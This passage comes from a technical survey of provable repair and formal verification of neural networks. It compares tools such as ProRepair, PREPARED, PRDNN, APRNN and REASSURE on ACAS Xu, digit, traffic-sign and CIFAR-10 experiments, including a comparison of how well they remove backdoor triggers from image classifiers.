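In the example, ReLU(x) equals x throughout the interval, so only ReLU(x − 1) needs bounds. With l = −0.5 and u = 0.5, the upper bound is 0.5x − 0.25 and the lower bound is k(x − 1). Substituting them gives

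−x + k(x − 1) ≤ y ≤ −0.5x − 0.25.

The right-hand side is largest at x = 0.5, where it equals −0.5. With k = 1, the left-hand side is −1 for every x. The bounds are therefore [−1, −0.5], which is the exact range. A poor choice of k loosens the lower bound. For example, k = 0 makes the left-hand side −x, so the lower bound is −1.5 again.

Every k from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a program can safely search for the best value. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 verification competition, runs this search by gradient ascent, as Ladner and colleagues describe. In a deeper network, the verifier starts at the output and replaces each unit by its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its coefficient, until only the inputs remain. It then finds the extreme value over a box by setting each input to one of its two limits.

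The bounds are not always this tight. After the repair that halved its output weights, the toy network from the first section computes 50·ReLU(x − 0.50) − 100·ReLU(x − 0.51) + 50·ReLU(x − 0.52). Its output never exceeds 0.5 on [0, 1], but interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 49, and the relaxation above gives 24.99 even with the best possible k. Both limits are far too loose to prove that the output stays at or below 0.5.

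### Splitting the region

Bounds get tighter on smaller regions, so a verifier can cut the region into parts and prove the property on each. For the network y = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), interval arithmetic improves as follows:

| Cuts in [0.5, 1.5] | Interval bounds on y |
|---|---|
| None | −1.5 to 0 |
| At x = 1 | −1.5 to −0.5 |
| Also every 0.1 from there to 1.5 | −1.1 to −0.5 |
| Also every 0.01 from there to 1.5 | −1.01 to −0.5 |

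To the right of x = 1, a part of width w gives a lower limit of −1 − w on y. The cuts in the third row therefore prove y ≥ −1.2, but no finite number of cuts can prove y ≥ −1, even though it is true. Linear relaxation proves both properties without cuts.

For the repaired toy network, linear relaxation needs six cuts if the verifier always halves the unproved part. The first cut leaves [0, 0.5], where the output is 0, and [0.5, 1], where the best upper limit drops from 24.99 to 0.98. After each of the next four cuts, only the part starting at 0.5 remains unproved, and its upper limit falls to 0.96, 0.92, 0.84 and 0.68. The sixth cut lowers the limit to exactly 0.5 on [0.5, 0.515625], which completes the proof with seven parts. Most of the parts are large because the verifier only has to cut finely around the peak.

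The choice of cuts matters much more when there are many inputs. Halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Verifiers therefore cut one dimension at a time, or split on a unit instead of an input. To split on a unit, the verifier treats z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 as separate cases, and the unit is linear in each. Once the verifier has split on every unstable unit, the network is affine in each case, and a linear program can settle that case exactly. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks, but it can require up to 2ⁿ cases for n unstable units.

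The general procedure, called branch and bound, computes bounds, discards the parts of the region where the bounds prove the property, and splits the rest. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, observed that the best tools were converging on branch and bound with linear bounds computed on graphics processors, and the same approach won again in 2026. On ACAS Xu, SuperSimple, which uses linear relaxation with optimised k but doesn't split, proved fewer than half of the true properties, which suggests that splitting contributes a lot.

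### ProRepair: adjust, verify, split

A verifier of this kind can check a repair, but it doesn't identify which weights to change. Ma and colleagues' tool, ProRepair, alternates between checking the repair and choosing weight changes. It splits the network at an intermediate layer, whose values they call features. It changes only the early layers, which compute the features from the input, and keeps the later layers that compute the output from them.

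The steps are easiest to follow on the network y = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1). As in the previous section, the output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x in [0.5, 1.5]. The features are the two ReLU values.

1. **Find a counterexample.** ProRepair computes linear bounds over the region and keeps the requirements that they fail to prove. Here the upper limit of −0.5 proves y ≤ −0.4, but the lower limit of −1 doesn't prove y ≥ −0.8. The tool picks the input where the bounds look worst and runs the network on it. In this case the lower bound is −1 everywhere, so any input could come up. At x = 1.5 the output is −1, a real violation.
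2. **Choose a target box in feature space.** The features at x = 1.5 are (1.5, 0.5). ProRepair places a small box around them and bounds the output of the later layers over that box. If this fails to prove the requirements, it moves the centre to the most promising corner and tries again. With a radius of 0.1, the centre moves to (1.4, 0.6) and then to (1.3, 0.7). All features in the last box give outputs between −0.8 and −0.4.
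3. **Adjust the early layers.** Gradient descent changes the early weights and biases so that the features of the counterexample move towards the centre of the box. For example, lowering the weight and bias of the first unit by 0.04 each and raising those of the second by 0.04 moves the features to (1.4, 0.6), a corner of the target box. The output at x = 1.5 is now −0.8, which is acceptable.
4. **Verify the whole region.** The adjusted network still outputs less than −0.8 for every x between 0.875 and 1.5, with a minimum of about −0.85 near x = 0.92. The new bounds therefore don't prove the requirement.
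5. **Split and repeat.** ProRepair halves every region that lacks a proof and looks for counterexamples in the halves.

Step 3 targets the centre of the box because the adjustment could stall just outside the box if the tool minimised the distance to the nearest point instead. That distance and its gradient would vanish as the features approached the surface. Ma and colleagues prove that, with the centre as the target, the output is acceptable once the distance to the centre is no larger than the box's radius.

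The repairs change the early layers because the later ones determine which features lead to which outputs. Altering the later layers to correct a few inputs can also change the results for many others.

The input from step 1 may actually satisfy the requirement. Suppose the requirement is y ≥ −1.2 and the verifier uses k = 0, which gives the lower bound −x. This bound is lowest at x = 1.5, where it equals −1.5, but the actual output there is −1. Splitting the interval at x = 1 fixes this, because the second unit is active throughout the right half and the bound is exact there.

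ProRepair decides where to cut a region by scoring each input dimension. The score is the region's width in that dimension multiplied by the size of the dimension's coefficients in the unproved bounds. A dimension 100 units wide with a coefficient of 0.01 scores 1, and one 2 units wide with a coefficient of 3 scores 6, so the tool halves the second.

Ma and colleagues prove that the algorithm is sound, meaning that it returns a repaired network only if that network satisfies every property in the specification. This holds because the algorithm returns a network only when the bounds prove every requirement on every part, and the parts together cover the original regions. The repair step can therefore use gradient descent, which guarantees nothing itself, without weakening the guarantee. The theorem assumes that the computed bounds are correct, but rounding errors can make them wrong.

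ProRepair isn't guaranteed to return a network. It stops without one when it has more than 10,000 parts or when it fails to correct the individual counterexamples. Such a failure doesn't prove that no repair exists, because a different starting point, box radius or intermediate layer, or a larger budget, might have led to one. Ma and colleagues found that a stronger verifier let ProRepair handle regions with more dimensions, so some of its failures come from loose bounds. An "infeasible" result from PRDNN, by contrast, does rule out a repair of the chosen layer.

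The ACAS Xu properties cover large regions, on which linear bounds can work poorly. For the ACAS Xu networks, Ma and colleagues also ran a complete verifier each time the number of parts doubled, starting at 100. ProRepair repaired all 36 of these networks.

Unlike the tools in the previous section, which need linear pieces, ProRepair can use any activation function for which the verifier has linear bounds, including smooth ones such as tanh. The regions must be boxes, however, because halving a region along a dimension does not carry over directly to round balls.

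### PREPARED: bounds as functions of the weights

ProRepair computes bounds for fixed weights, so it has to recompute them whenever it changes the weights. In *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (2024), Tao and Thakur showed how to write the bounds as functions of the unknown weights. Their tool PREPARED then solves a linear program to find the smallest change to the weights that brings the bounds inside Q. Unlike APRNN, which both researchers had worked on earlier, PREPARED doesn't need the corners of each region.

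The difficulty is the product w·x, where w is unknown and x can be anything between l and u. For any fixed w, the largest value of the product is the larger of l·w and u·w. An unknown U is therefore a valid upper limit if

U ≥ l·w and U ≥ u·w.

Both conditions are linear in w and U, whatever the sign of w. Similarly, a lower limit L must satisfy L ≤ l·w and L ≤ u·w.

For the ReLU that follows, the upper limit U′ must satisfy U′ ≥ U and U′ ≥ 0. These constraints capture the upper limit exactly, whereas the straight line used in ordinary verification requires known limits on the unit's input. The lower limit is L′ = cL, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. PREPARED fixes c in advance because the formula would otherwise multiply two unknowns, c and L.

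The same obstacle arises in deeper layers, because the limits of their inputs are unknown. PREPARED freezes the weights of those layers and changes only their biases. Users can also freeze the first layers completely, so that the size of the linear program depends only on the last few layers. Tao and Thakur used this option to edit large networks, including BERT language models that classify the sentiment of text.

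Any solution of the linear program provably satisfies the property, and solvers can find one in time polynomial in the size of the network. However, many networks that satisfy the property don't meet the program's constraints.

In the one-input network, for example, lowering the first unit's weight from 1 to 0.8 is enough to keep the output between −0.8 and −0.4 on [0.5, 1.5]. But this repair violates PREPARED's constraints, which put the first ReLU value in [0.4, 1.2] and the second in [0, 0.5], so the computed output range is [−1.2, 0.1].

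A larger change does satisfy the constraints. It lowers the first weight to 0.4 and the second to 2/3, and adds an output bias of −0.2. The network's output on the interval is then −0.4x − 0.2, which ranges from −0.4 to −0.8 as required. With c = 1 for the first unit and c = 0 for the second, this is the smallest change that satisfies the constraints, and its total is about 1.13, compared with 0.2.

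If only the two input weights may change, PREPARED's linear program has no solution, although lowering one of them by 0.2 would work. An infeasible result therefore shows only that no change passes PREPARED's test. A repair may still exist, so the result is weaker than it is for PRDNN.

Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED on networks from the 2022 verification competition that violated their properties. It repaired each of 423 cases with a single property in at most 45 seconds. Two comparison methods, which they built by combining earlier editing techniques with a verifier, solved 185 and 117 of the cases within ten minutes each. PREPARED's constraints may be stricter than necessary, but they still allowed a solution in all 423 cases.

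### Patch modules and fairness properties

PatchPro (Chi, Ma and others, 2025) adds patch modules to the network to improve local robustness, so each region is the neighbourhood of a chosen input. A patch corrects the network's output throughout a neighbourhood, and formal verification proves that the correction is sufficient. PatchPro chooses patches heuristically for inputs outside these neighbourhoods, so it may improve the network there too, but without a proof.

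REASSURE also adds patches, but it builds each one for a linear piece. PatchPro builds them for the neighbourhoods that engineers want to protect, so it does not need to list all the linear pieces in a neighbourhood.

Proofs over a region can also cover properties other than robustness, such as fairness. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) requires a network to treat similar individuals alike. For a loan model, the region around an applicant could contain every applicant with nearly the same income and debts, of any sex and any age. The model would have to give all of them the same decision.

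This fairness property is mathematically close to robustness, and existing verifiers can handle much of it. The main difference is that an image region allows tiny changes to every pixel, while a fairness region lets a few protected attributes take any possible value and allows small changes to the rest. The guarantee is only as good as the definition of "similar". If a postcode closely tracks ethnicity and the region keeps the postcode fixed, the model can satisfy the property and still disadvantage an ethnic group.

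Some fairness properties compare pairs of inputs. One version of counterfactual fairness requires that switching a protected attribute not change the decision for any applicant in a large region. A verifier can check this by using two copies of the network with linked inputs. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* proves that, for ReLU networks, this check is exactly as hard in the worst case as checking an ordinary single-input property.

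### What complexity theory rules out

Deciding whether a ReLU network satisfies a property throughout a region is co-NP-complete. The problem is in co-NP because a counterexample is a short proof that the property fails, but no comparably short proof is known for every case where it holds. Katz and colleagues prove NP-completeness instead because they consider the complementary question of whether a violation exists.

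*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* shows where the hardness comes from by converting a logical formula into a small ReLU network. The formula has m clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the network has one input per variable. If every input is 0 or 1, the output is the number of clauses that this assignment satisfies. At any other input, the output is at most the number satisfied after rounding each input to 0 or 1.

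The output is then at most m − 0.5 for all inputs exactly when no assignment satisfies the whole formula. The network has two hidden layers, and its size grows in proportion to the formula's. A verifier that was fast and correct on every ReLU network would therefore quickly decide whether any such formula can be satisfied, which would imply P = NP.

Repair may be even harder than verification, because it also involves choosing weights. If the weights come from a finite grid, one can guess the new weights and then check them by solving an ordinary verification problem. Repair over a grid therefore lies in Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

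The argument changes with real-valued weights because weights in successive layers multiply each other, even in a network without activation functions. PRDNN and PREPARED avoid these products by keeping some of the weights fixed.

Checking a network without nonlinear activations is easy when its weights are known. The paper proves that if each weight can lie anywhere in a small range, deciding whether some combination of weights and inputs produces a given kind of output is complete for ∃ℝ, a class that contains NP and is probably larger. The related problem of repair over real weights belongs to a class one level above ∃ℝ.

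The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that repair over a grid is complete for Σ₂ᵖ. If it is, no procedure, including a loop like ProRepair's, could decide every repair problem with a polynomial number of calls to a verifier, even if each call were instantaneous, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The paper proves the corresponding statement for a different problem, detecting hidden backdoor triggers that use a fixed set of pixel values.

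Assuming P ≠ NP, these results rule out a method that is fast, sound and complete on all networks, but they allow methods that give up one of these properties. PREPARED runs in polynomial time because it rejects some valid repairs. ProRepair limits its running time by stopping at 10,000 parts. A complete verifier may need exponential time on some networks but only a few seconds on most others. The difficulty of a problem doesn't affect the validity of a proof that a tool has already found.

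The hard cases don't depend on finely tuned weights, though, so they shouldn't be dismissed as artificial. The same paper cites a result by Soltanalian on networks whose weights carry random noise. No sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time on average over this noise, unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem quickly. How often hard cases occur in trained networks is an empirical question.

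### The networks that verifiers handle

Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (about 94%) in the main track of the 2026 verification competition. It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in 1,182. Kaulen and colleagues report 2,575 settled problems for the same tool in 2025, but on 16 problem sets instead of 24, so the increase doesn't measure progress.

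The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with no incorrect answers. Its developers had the AI coding tool Claude Code write it over two months.

The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000. The largest network, VGG-16, classifies ImageNet photographs and was also the largest in 2025. Its 18 problems allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values.

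Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. One set contains networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can split the input region into small pieces. The vision transformers in another set have at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers removed layers and attention heads because transformers are hard to verify, and the resulting models classify only about 60% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly.

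Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network to make stable units unstable without changing its outputs. The competition uses it to turn old, easy problems into harder ones.

The 94% also depends on how the problems were selected. The teams vote on which sets belong in the main track, and some designers remove the easiest cases in advance. The 2026 report describes a more regular sample, six image classifiers that their developer had trained to be easier to verify. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network, and 2,994 of the 60,000 runs, about 5%, timed out with neither a proof nor a counterexample. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, the timeout rate was 6.6% for the standard network and 14.3% for a wider version of it.

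## Experiments on repaired networks inside and outside the region

A repair's guarantee covers only inputs inside its region, but the repaired network also has to handle inputs outside it. The proofs in the previous two sections cover almost none of those outside inputs, so researchers run the repaired network on samples and count its mistakes.

### The three sets of inputs

Most experiments follow a design that Sotoudeh and Thakur used in 2021. It needs three separate sets of inputs:

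- The repair set is the specification itself, such as 100 misclassified foggy digits. Efficacy is the share of it that the repaired network N′ gets right.
- The generalization set contains similar faulty inputs that the repair tool never received, such as 9,000 other foggy digits. Generalization is the accuracy of N′ on this set minus the accuracy of the original network N.
- The drawdown set contains unrelated inputs, such as clean digits. Drawdown is the accuracy of N on this set minus the accuracy of N′.

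If a repair raises accuracy on foggy digits from 20% to 65% and lowers it on clean digits from 96% to 93%, its generalization is 45 points and its drawdown is 3 points.

Only efficacy is guaranteed. Any network that a sound method returns has 100% efficacy, even if the repair set contains infinitely many inputs. Generalization and drawdown are test results on finite samples. They are also net figures, so a repair that corrects 50 clean digits and breaks 50 others has a drawdown of zero.

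### PRDNN against fine-tuning

Later tools do better than PRDNN on most tasks, so its original tests are now mainly of historical interest. But they include a detailed comparison with fine-tuning, which sometimes did better than PRDNN.

In the fog experiment, each line in the repair set runs from a clean digit to its foggy version. Fine-tuning can't use a whole line, so Sotoudeh and Thakur sampled as many random points from the lines as PRDNN had key points, and fine-tuned until the network classified all of them correctly. They tried two learning rates, which set the size of each training step. The table gives drawdown on 10,000 clean digits, then generalization on their 10,000 foggy versions, both in percentage points.

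| Lines | PRDNN, middle layer | PRDNN, last layer | Fine-tuning, rate 0.05 | Fine-tuning, rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 / 30.7 | 5.7 / 32.1 | 56.0 / 4.2 | 8.3 / 27.5 |
| 25 | 1.8 / 35.5 | 5.5 / 38.3 | 36.5 / 22.4 | 3.8 / 51.0 |
| 50 | 2.6 / 38.3 | 5.9 / 44.5 | 85.2 / −8.2 (timed out) | 4.7 / 55.8 |
| 100 | 2.4 / 42.9 | 5.9 / 46.0 | 31.4 / 37.7 | 3.2 / 60.0 |

With the lower learning rate and at least 25 lines, fine-tuning beat the last-layer repair on both measures. The middle-layer repair always had the lowest drawdown, but at 100 lines fine-tuning generalized 17 points better than it did. The paper calls fine-tuning's advantage in generalization slight, which seems inconsistent with these numbers.

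PRDNN's advantage is a proof that its repaired network is correct for every amount of fog on the 100 lines. The fine-tuned network may also be correct on all of them. Listing its linear pieces along the lines would show whether it is, probably within seconds, but the comparison doesn't include this check. Fine-tuning's results depended heavily on the learning rate, and an engineer who tried only 0.05 would have concluded that fine-tuning ruins the network.

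PRDNN's advantage was clearer in the SqueezeNet experiment. The network had to classify 752 difficult photographs from nine classes, and the drawdown set was about 500 ordinary ones. Repairing the best layer with PRDNN lowered accuracy on the drawdown set by 5.3 points and took eight and a half minutes. Fine-tuning lowered it by 13.4 or 15.4 points, depending on the settings, and took between 82 and 153 minutes. A gentler form of fine-tuning, which changed one layer and stopped early, lost no accuracy on the ordinary photographs but classified only 18% to 19% of the difficult ones correctly, about as many as before.

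The "best" layer is the one with the lowest drawdown on those same 500 photographs, so the 5.3 points are probably a little optimistic. Repairing early layers reduces accuracy much more. The experiment has no generalization set because the difficult photographs share no feature from which a repair could generalize.

The third test used N2,9, the ACAS Xu network that PRDNN repaired for property 8 on ten two-dimensional slices. Sotoudeh and Thakur collected 5,466 counterexamples from other slices and 5,466 control points that the original network handled correctly.

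| | Counterexamples still wrong | Control points newly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PRDNN | 290 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 216 | 650 |

The 290 remaining counterexamples prove that the repaired network still violates property 8. But the repair corrected 95% of the counterexamples outside the ten slices, which is an encouraging test result.

Fine-tuning even increased the number of errors on its own repair set from 3 to 181. With only 3 errors among more than 150,000 points, it had very little to learn from. The gentler version of fine-tuning, applied to either of the last two layers, corrected all 5,466 counterexamples and broke fewer than 1% of the control points. It still misclassified between 10 and 50 points in the repair set, so it doesn't count as a repair under the strict definition, but an engineer who cared only about the two sampled measures might have preferred it.

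### REASSURE keeps accuracy but barely generalizes

REASSURE confines each repair to one linear piece, so it should cause very little drawdown (loss of performance on other inputs), and the measurements are consistent with that. Fu and Li repaired 100 misclassified digits in a classifier with 98.0% test accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99.0% with REASSURE but fell to 96.1% with PRDNN and 81.9% with fine-tuning. The 100 digits came from the 10,000-image test set, so correcting them accounts for REASSURE's entire one-point gain. Retraining with the original data also raised accuracy to 99.0%.

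Their second test used HCAS, the three-input collision-avoidance network with 87 faulty linear pieces. The repair concerned intruders approaching from the left. To check for side effects, they used the mirror-image property for intruders from the right, which the network satisfied on 79 linear pieces before repair. REASSURE preserved the property on all 79. PRDNN caused violations on 8% of them when it repaired 20 or 50 faulty pieces, but on none when it repaired all 87. Accuracy was about 98% with REASSURE and between 83% and 90% with PRDNN, measured on the training data because no other data was available.

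A repair that changes almost nothing can easily preserve a network's accuracy. Tao and colleagues showed this with a lookup table, which stores the 100 foggy digits of the repair set with their correct labels and overrides the network when one of them appears. The table and REASSURE both had 100% efficacy, zero drawdown and zero generalization, so efficacy and drawdown together can't distinguish a useful repair from memorisation. The table was ready in under a second, while REASSURE took between 8 minutes and more than 4 hours, depending on the network.

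In principle, REASSURE offers more than the table because it repairs a whole linear piece around each digit. In 784 dimensions, however, these pieces are apparently so small that other foggy digits almost never fall into them. The patches also slow the network down. After 500 patches, one digit classifier needed a minute and 8 gigabytes of graphics memory to classify a single image.

Attaching the patches at a later layer slightly lowers accuracy. When Fu and Li used this method to repair a ten-class version of AlexNet, an older image classifier, on 20 or 50 difficult photographs, its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 81.3%. Repairing it on 50 photographs with PRDNN lowered accuracy to 68.9%.

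### Four tools on damaged digits

Ma and colleagues compared ProRepair with PRDNN, APRNN and REASSURE on 15 versions of the same handwritten digits, including foggy, blurred and rotated ones. Each repair set had 100 images, and 9,000 others with the same damage served as the generalization set. These are the results for a classifier with six layers of 100 units, as accuracies after repair:

| | Clean digits | Damaged digits, average of 15 types | Foggy digits | Average repair time |
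|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 96.3% | 75.3% | 23.2% | – |
| ProRepair | 95.6% | 88.1% | 81.9% | 1.6 s |
| APRNN | 93.4% | 80.3% | 56.2% | 100 s |
| PRDNN | 93.8% | 76.7% | 30.0% | 5 s |
| REASSURE | 96.3% | 75.4% | 23.2% | 1,921 s |

ProRepair generalizes best by far and lowers clean accuracy by less than one point. The difference is largest for fog, where the original network did worst. For mild damage such as spatter, where accuracy was already 94%, even ProRepair gained less than a point.

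Some repairs made the network worse on the kind of damage they were meant to correct. After APRNN's repair for rotated digits, the network classified all 100 repair images correctly, but its accuracy on other rotated digits fell from 81.4% to 77.8%. For sheared digits, accuracy fell from 91.1% to 86.1%.

The losses grew on deeper or wider classifiers. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.8 points with ProRepair, 9.0 with APRNN and 10.4 with PRDNN across this network and two with nine layers. The activation function also matters. In their own tests of APRNN, Tao and colleagues repaired 100 foggy digits in a small network with GELU activations. The repair succeeded but lowered accuracy on clean digits by 42 points.

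A generalization set that contains only one class can hide a fault in the repaired network. Tao and colleagues repaired the regions spanned by rotated copies of a foggy "8". Accuracy on the generalization set, which consisted of other rotated foggy 8s, rose from 37% to 98%, and accuracy on clean digits improved slightly. A network that had started to call every foggy digit an "8" could have produced the same results. Testing on foggy 3s and 5s would have shown whether this had happened.

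### Full efficacy with ruined accuracy

The largest losses occurred in backdoor repair. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds altered images to the training data so that the network gives a chosen answer whenever an image contains a hidden pattern, called the trigger. In the "Blend" attack, the trigger is a fixed pattern of random noise mixed into the image at 20% strength.

Ma and colleagues planted this backdoor in a VGG11 image classifier trained on German traffic signs. They used each tool to correct the network's classifications of 50 signs that carried the trigger. They also tested two methods without guarantees, which were additionally given 1% of the training data in clean form. I-REPAIR locates the weights responsible for the errors and fine-tunes them, while SEAM makes the network unlearn the faulty behaviour and then retrains it briefly.

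| | Repair set correct | Clean signs correct | Other signs with the trigger correct | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 0% | 97.6% | 1.2% | – |
| PRDNN | 100% | 8.4% | 10.6% | 6,018 s |
| APRNN | 100% | 5.4% | 11.8% | 342 s |
| ProRepair | 100% | 96.7% | 88.8% | 1.5 s |
| SEAM | 90% | 80.5% | 55.5% | 0.8 s |
| I-REPAIR | 6% | 96.6% | 1.9% | 2.1 s |

The networks repaired by PRDNN and APRNN provably classify the 50 signs correctly, as the tools' theorems guarantee, but both are useless as traffic-sign classifiers. The specification contained only those 50 images and did not require the networks to keep recognising others. Both tools minimise the change to the weights, which is meant to limit the damage, but here even the smallest change they found was destructive.

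The likely cause is that PRDNN and APRNN changed the last layers. A trigger alters the features that the early layers compute, so signs of many classes get features similar to those of the attacker's chosen class. Separating these signs again in the last layers distorts the boundaries between all the classes. ProRepair instead corrects the features.

The setup may have contributed to this. Repairing a full layer of a network this large takes too much memory, so Ma and colleagues let PRDNN and APRNN change only some rows of one weight matrix. With fewer weights to adjust, the methods may have had to change each one more.

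Not every backdoor repair causes losses this large, either. For a ResNet-18 classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, with a white square as the trigger, repair lowered accuracy by 1.2 points with PRDNN, 0.7 with APRNN and 3.1 with ProRepair. ProRepair still generalized far better, with 90% of the other triggered images classified correctly, compared with 37% for PRDNN and 30% for APRNN. When Tao and colleagues used APRNN to correct 50 difficult photographs in VGG19, a larger relative of VGG11, top-1 accuracy on 50,000 ordinary photographs fell by only 0.7 points. Because drawdown depends strongly on the network and the fault, engineers have to measure it for every repair.

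### ACAS Xu in five dimensions

APRNN was the first of these tools to repair five-dimensional input regions of an ACAS Xu network, N2,9. Tao and colleagues chose 24 small boxes in which the network violated at least one of five safety properties. The repair also had to keep the advisory constant within each box. PRDNN can't handle such boxes, so they gave it 1,368 points from the boxes instead.

The generalization set contained 169,625 violations outside the boxes. APRNN corrected all of them, and PRDNN corrected 92.6%. To measure drawdown, they checked almost 284 million points where the original network satisfied the properties. APRNN introduced violations at 0.60% of these points, or about 1.7 million, and PRDNN at 0.45%. The repair with the stronger guarantee thus caused slightly more new violations elsewhere. Their later repair covers the full regions of all five properties, so the proof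 rules out new violations there. They report no drawdown for that repair, so it is unclear how the advisories changed in situations outside the five properties.

Ma and colleagues then tested 36 networks instead of one, all on property 2, which concerns a distant intruder much slower than the drone. ProRepair repaired all 36, in 0.9 to 21 seconds each, while APRNN repaired 8. Part of ProRepair's success comes from how it chooses where to split a region. When it split the widest dimension instead, it repaired 34 networks and needed more than twice as many steps.

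N2,9 is among the 28 networks on which APRNN failed in this comparison, although Tao and colleagues had reported repairing it for five properties, including property 2. The two groups may have used different versions of that property. In the original version by Katz and colleagues, "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score. Ma and colleagues write that it must have the lowest, which is much stricter. Ma and colleagues also divided the region differently before running APRNN. ProRepair's 36 successful repairs to APRNN's 8 are therefore good evidence that ProRepair handles this task well, but weaker evidence of how well APRNN can perform.

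The comparison also doesn't measure side effects. The training and test data for ACAS Xu are not public, so Ma and colleagues recorded how many parts ProRepair split each region into (between 22 and 445), which measures the effort of the repair rather than the quality of the network. A network that always advised "clear of conflict" would satisfy their version of property 2 and count as a success. ProRepair's networks are very unlikely to behave this way, since ProRepair starts from a working network and adjusts it gradually, but the published numbers don't rule it out.

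A repair also changes the network's weights, so earlier proofs, such as those of property 3 by Katz and colleagues, no longer apply. An engineer who repairs a network for property 2 has to verify property 3 again or include it in the specification.

### Regions with more dimensions

Experiments on image classifiers have mainly tested how many input values can vary at once. Ma and colleagues first let a few pixels of a misclassified digit change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both tools did well with fewer than ten pixels. APRNN lost at most 1.3 points of accuracy and ProRepair at most 0.4. With 16 pixels, APRNN succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, took more than 12,000 seconds on average and lost up to 20 points, while ProRepair finished in under a second with almost no loss.

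They then tried larger regions on CIFAR-10 photographs, where each pixel value could change by up to 2/255. The table shows how many of 50 repairs succeeded when ProRepair used linear relaxation and when it used simple interval bounds.

| Values that may vary | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear relaxation | 50 | 50 | 49 | 49 | 48 | 48 | 41 | 41 |
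| Interval bounds | 49 | 46 | 39 | 22 | 11 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

With linear relaxation, accuracy after repair stayed close to 76.3% as the regions grew. The verifier limited how large the regions could be. Even 160 values are only about 5% of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image, and an attacker would not restrict changes to them.

ProRepair also succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts when all 784 pixels of a digit could vary, but only by 0.001. The proof is valid and covers infinitely many inputs. However, image files usually store brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so the original is the only ordinary image file in a region this small.

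PREPARED has repaired larger networks on regions of a more realistic size. Tao and Thakur required a CIFAR-10 classifier with 17 million parameters to be robust around 50 foggy images when every input value could change by up to 0.5/255. They compared PREPARED with APRNN and with ordinary training methods in which a verifier checks the network after each round.

| | Regions proved | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time |
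|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 0 of 50 | 79.2% | 75.8% | – |
| PREPARED | 50 of 50 | 75.3% | 71.5% | 88 s |
| DL2 with a verifier | 50 of 50 | 73.6% | 70.4% | 4,780 s |
| SABR with a verifier | 50 of 50 | 57.1% | 52.7% | 38 s |
| APRNN | 5 of 50 | 79.0% | 75.1% | 20 s |

Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier can prove that the network gives the right label throughout the image's region. PREPARED made this proof possible for 50 images for which it had not been possible before, but lost it for about 4% of the test set, or about 400 images if the set has the usual 10,000. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how important the 50 images are.

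DL2 is a fine-tuning method that turns logical requirements into training penalties. Combined with a verifier, it reached the same guarantee as PREPARED but lost 1.7 points more accuracy and took 54 times as long. On a second classifier, with 52 million parameters and 200 classes, the combination had proved the guarantee for only 47 of the 50 regions after four hours. PREPARED proved it for all 50 in 11 minutes, but certified accuracy fell from 20.5% to 16.8%.

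On networks from the 2022 verification competition, PREPARED repaired 62 of the 66 cases in which a network had to satisfy all its properties at once, in addition to the 423 cases with a single property. The competition supplies no test data for accuracy, so, as with the ACAS Xu results, it is unknown how well the repaired networks still perform their original tasks.

### The choice of baselines and inputs

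Every comparison in this section comes from researchers introducing one of the tools compared. They usually know their own tool best, and the other tools' results depend on choices such as which layer to repair. Ma and colleagues write that they tried to pick the best layer for PRDNN and APRNN, but some of their numbers still differ widely from earlier ones. For regions with up to 16 pixels, Tao and colleagues had reported a worst loss of less than 0.5 points for APRNN, compared with 20 points in Ma and colleagues' later test. Both tests used a classifier of the same size and let pixels change by the same amount, but the earlier one used five foggy digits and the later one used misclassified training images. Both results may therefore be correct, but nobody seems to have repeated either test with the other's images.

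In one comparison, bad tuning by a competitor can't explain the difference in results. Fu and Li could not run the code of an older method by Goldberger and others, so they measured networks that its developers had repaired and published themselves. The task was to remove watermarks, which are images with deliberately planted labels. After the older method had removed 100 of them, accuracy on ordinary digits had fallen from 96.8% to 5.1%. REASSURE removed the same watermarks without any loss of accuracy.

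The choice of networks and regions also limits what an engineer can conclude from these results. Most region-wise repairs involve classifiers of small images or networks with few inputs. Repairs of networks with 60 million parameters or more, such as VGG19, cover only individual images. The regions are often ones that suit the tools, such as two-dimensional slices for PRDNN or boxes with few free pixels for APRNN.

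Inputs just outside the repaired region also get little attention. A clean digit is usually far from a foggy one, so a drawdown set of clean digits reveals little about the network's behavior right next to the region, where a repair could plausibly do the most harm. Fu and Li did sample points near the repaired digits, but measured how much the outputs changed, not whether they were correct. The dense grid that Tao and colleagues used for ACAS Xu comes closer to a proper check because it includes points around the repaired boxes. Such a grid is feasible with five inputs, but not with the 784 pixels of a digit.

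## What attacks and random samples can show

The accuracy figures in the previous section come from fixed collections of inputs, such as 9,000 foggy digits that were not selected for difficulty. An attack instead searches a region for a counterexample, using the network itself to decide where to look next. If it finds none, either the property holds or the attack missed a counterexample.

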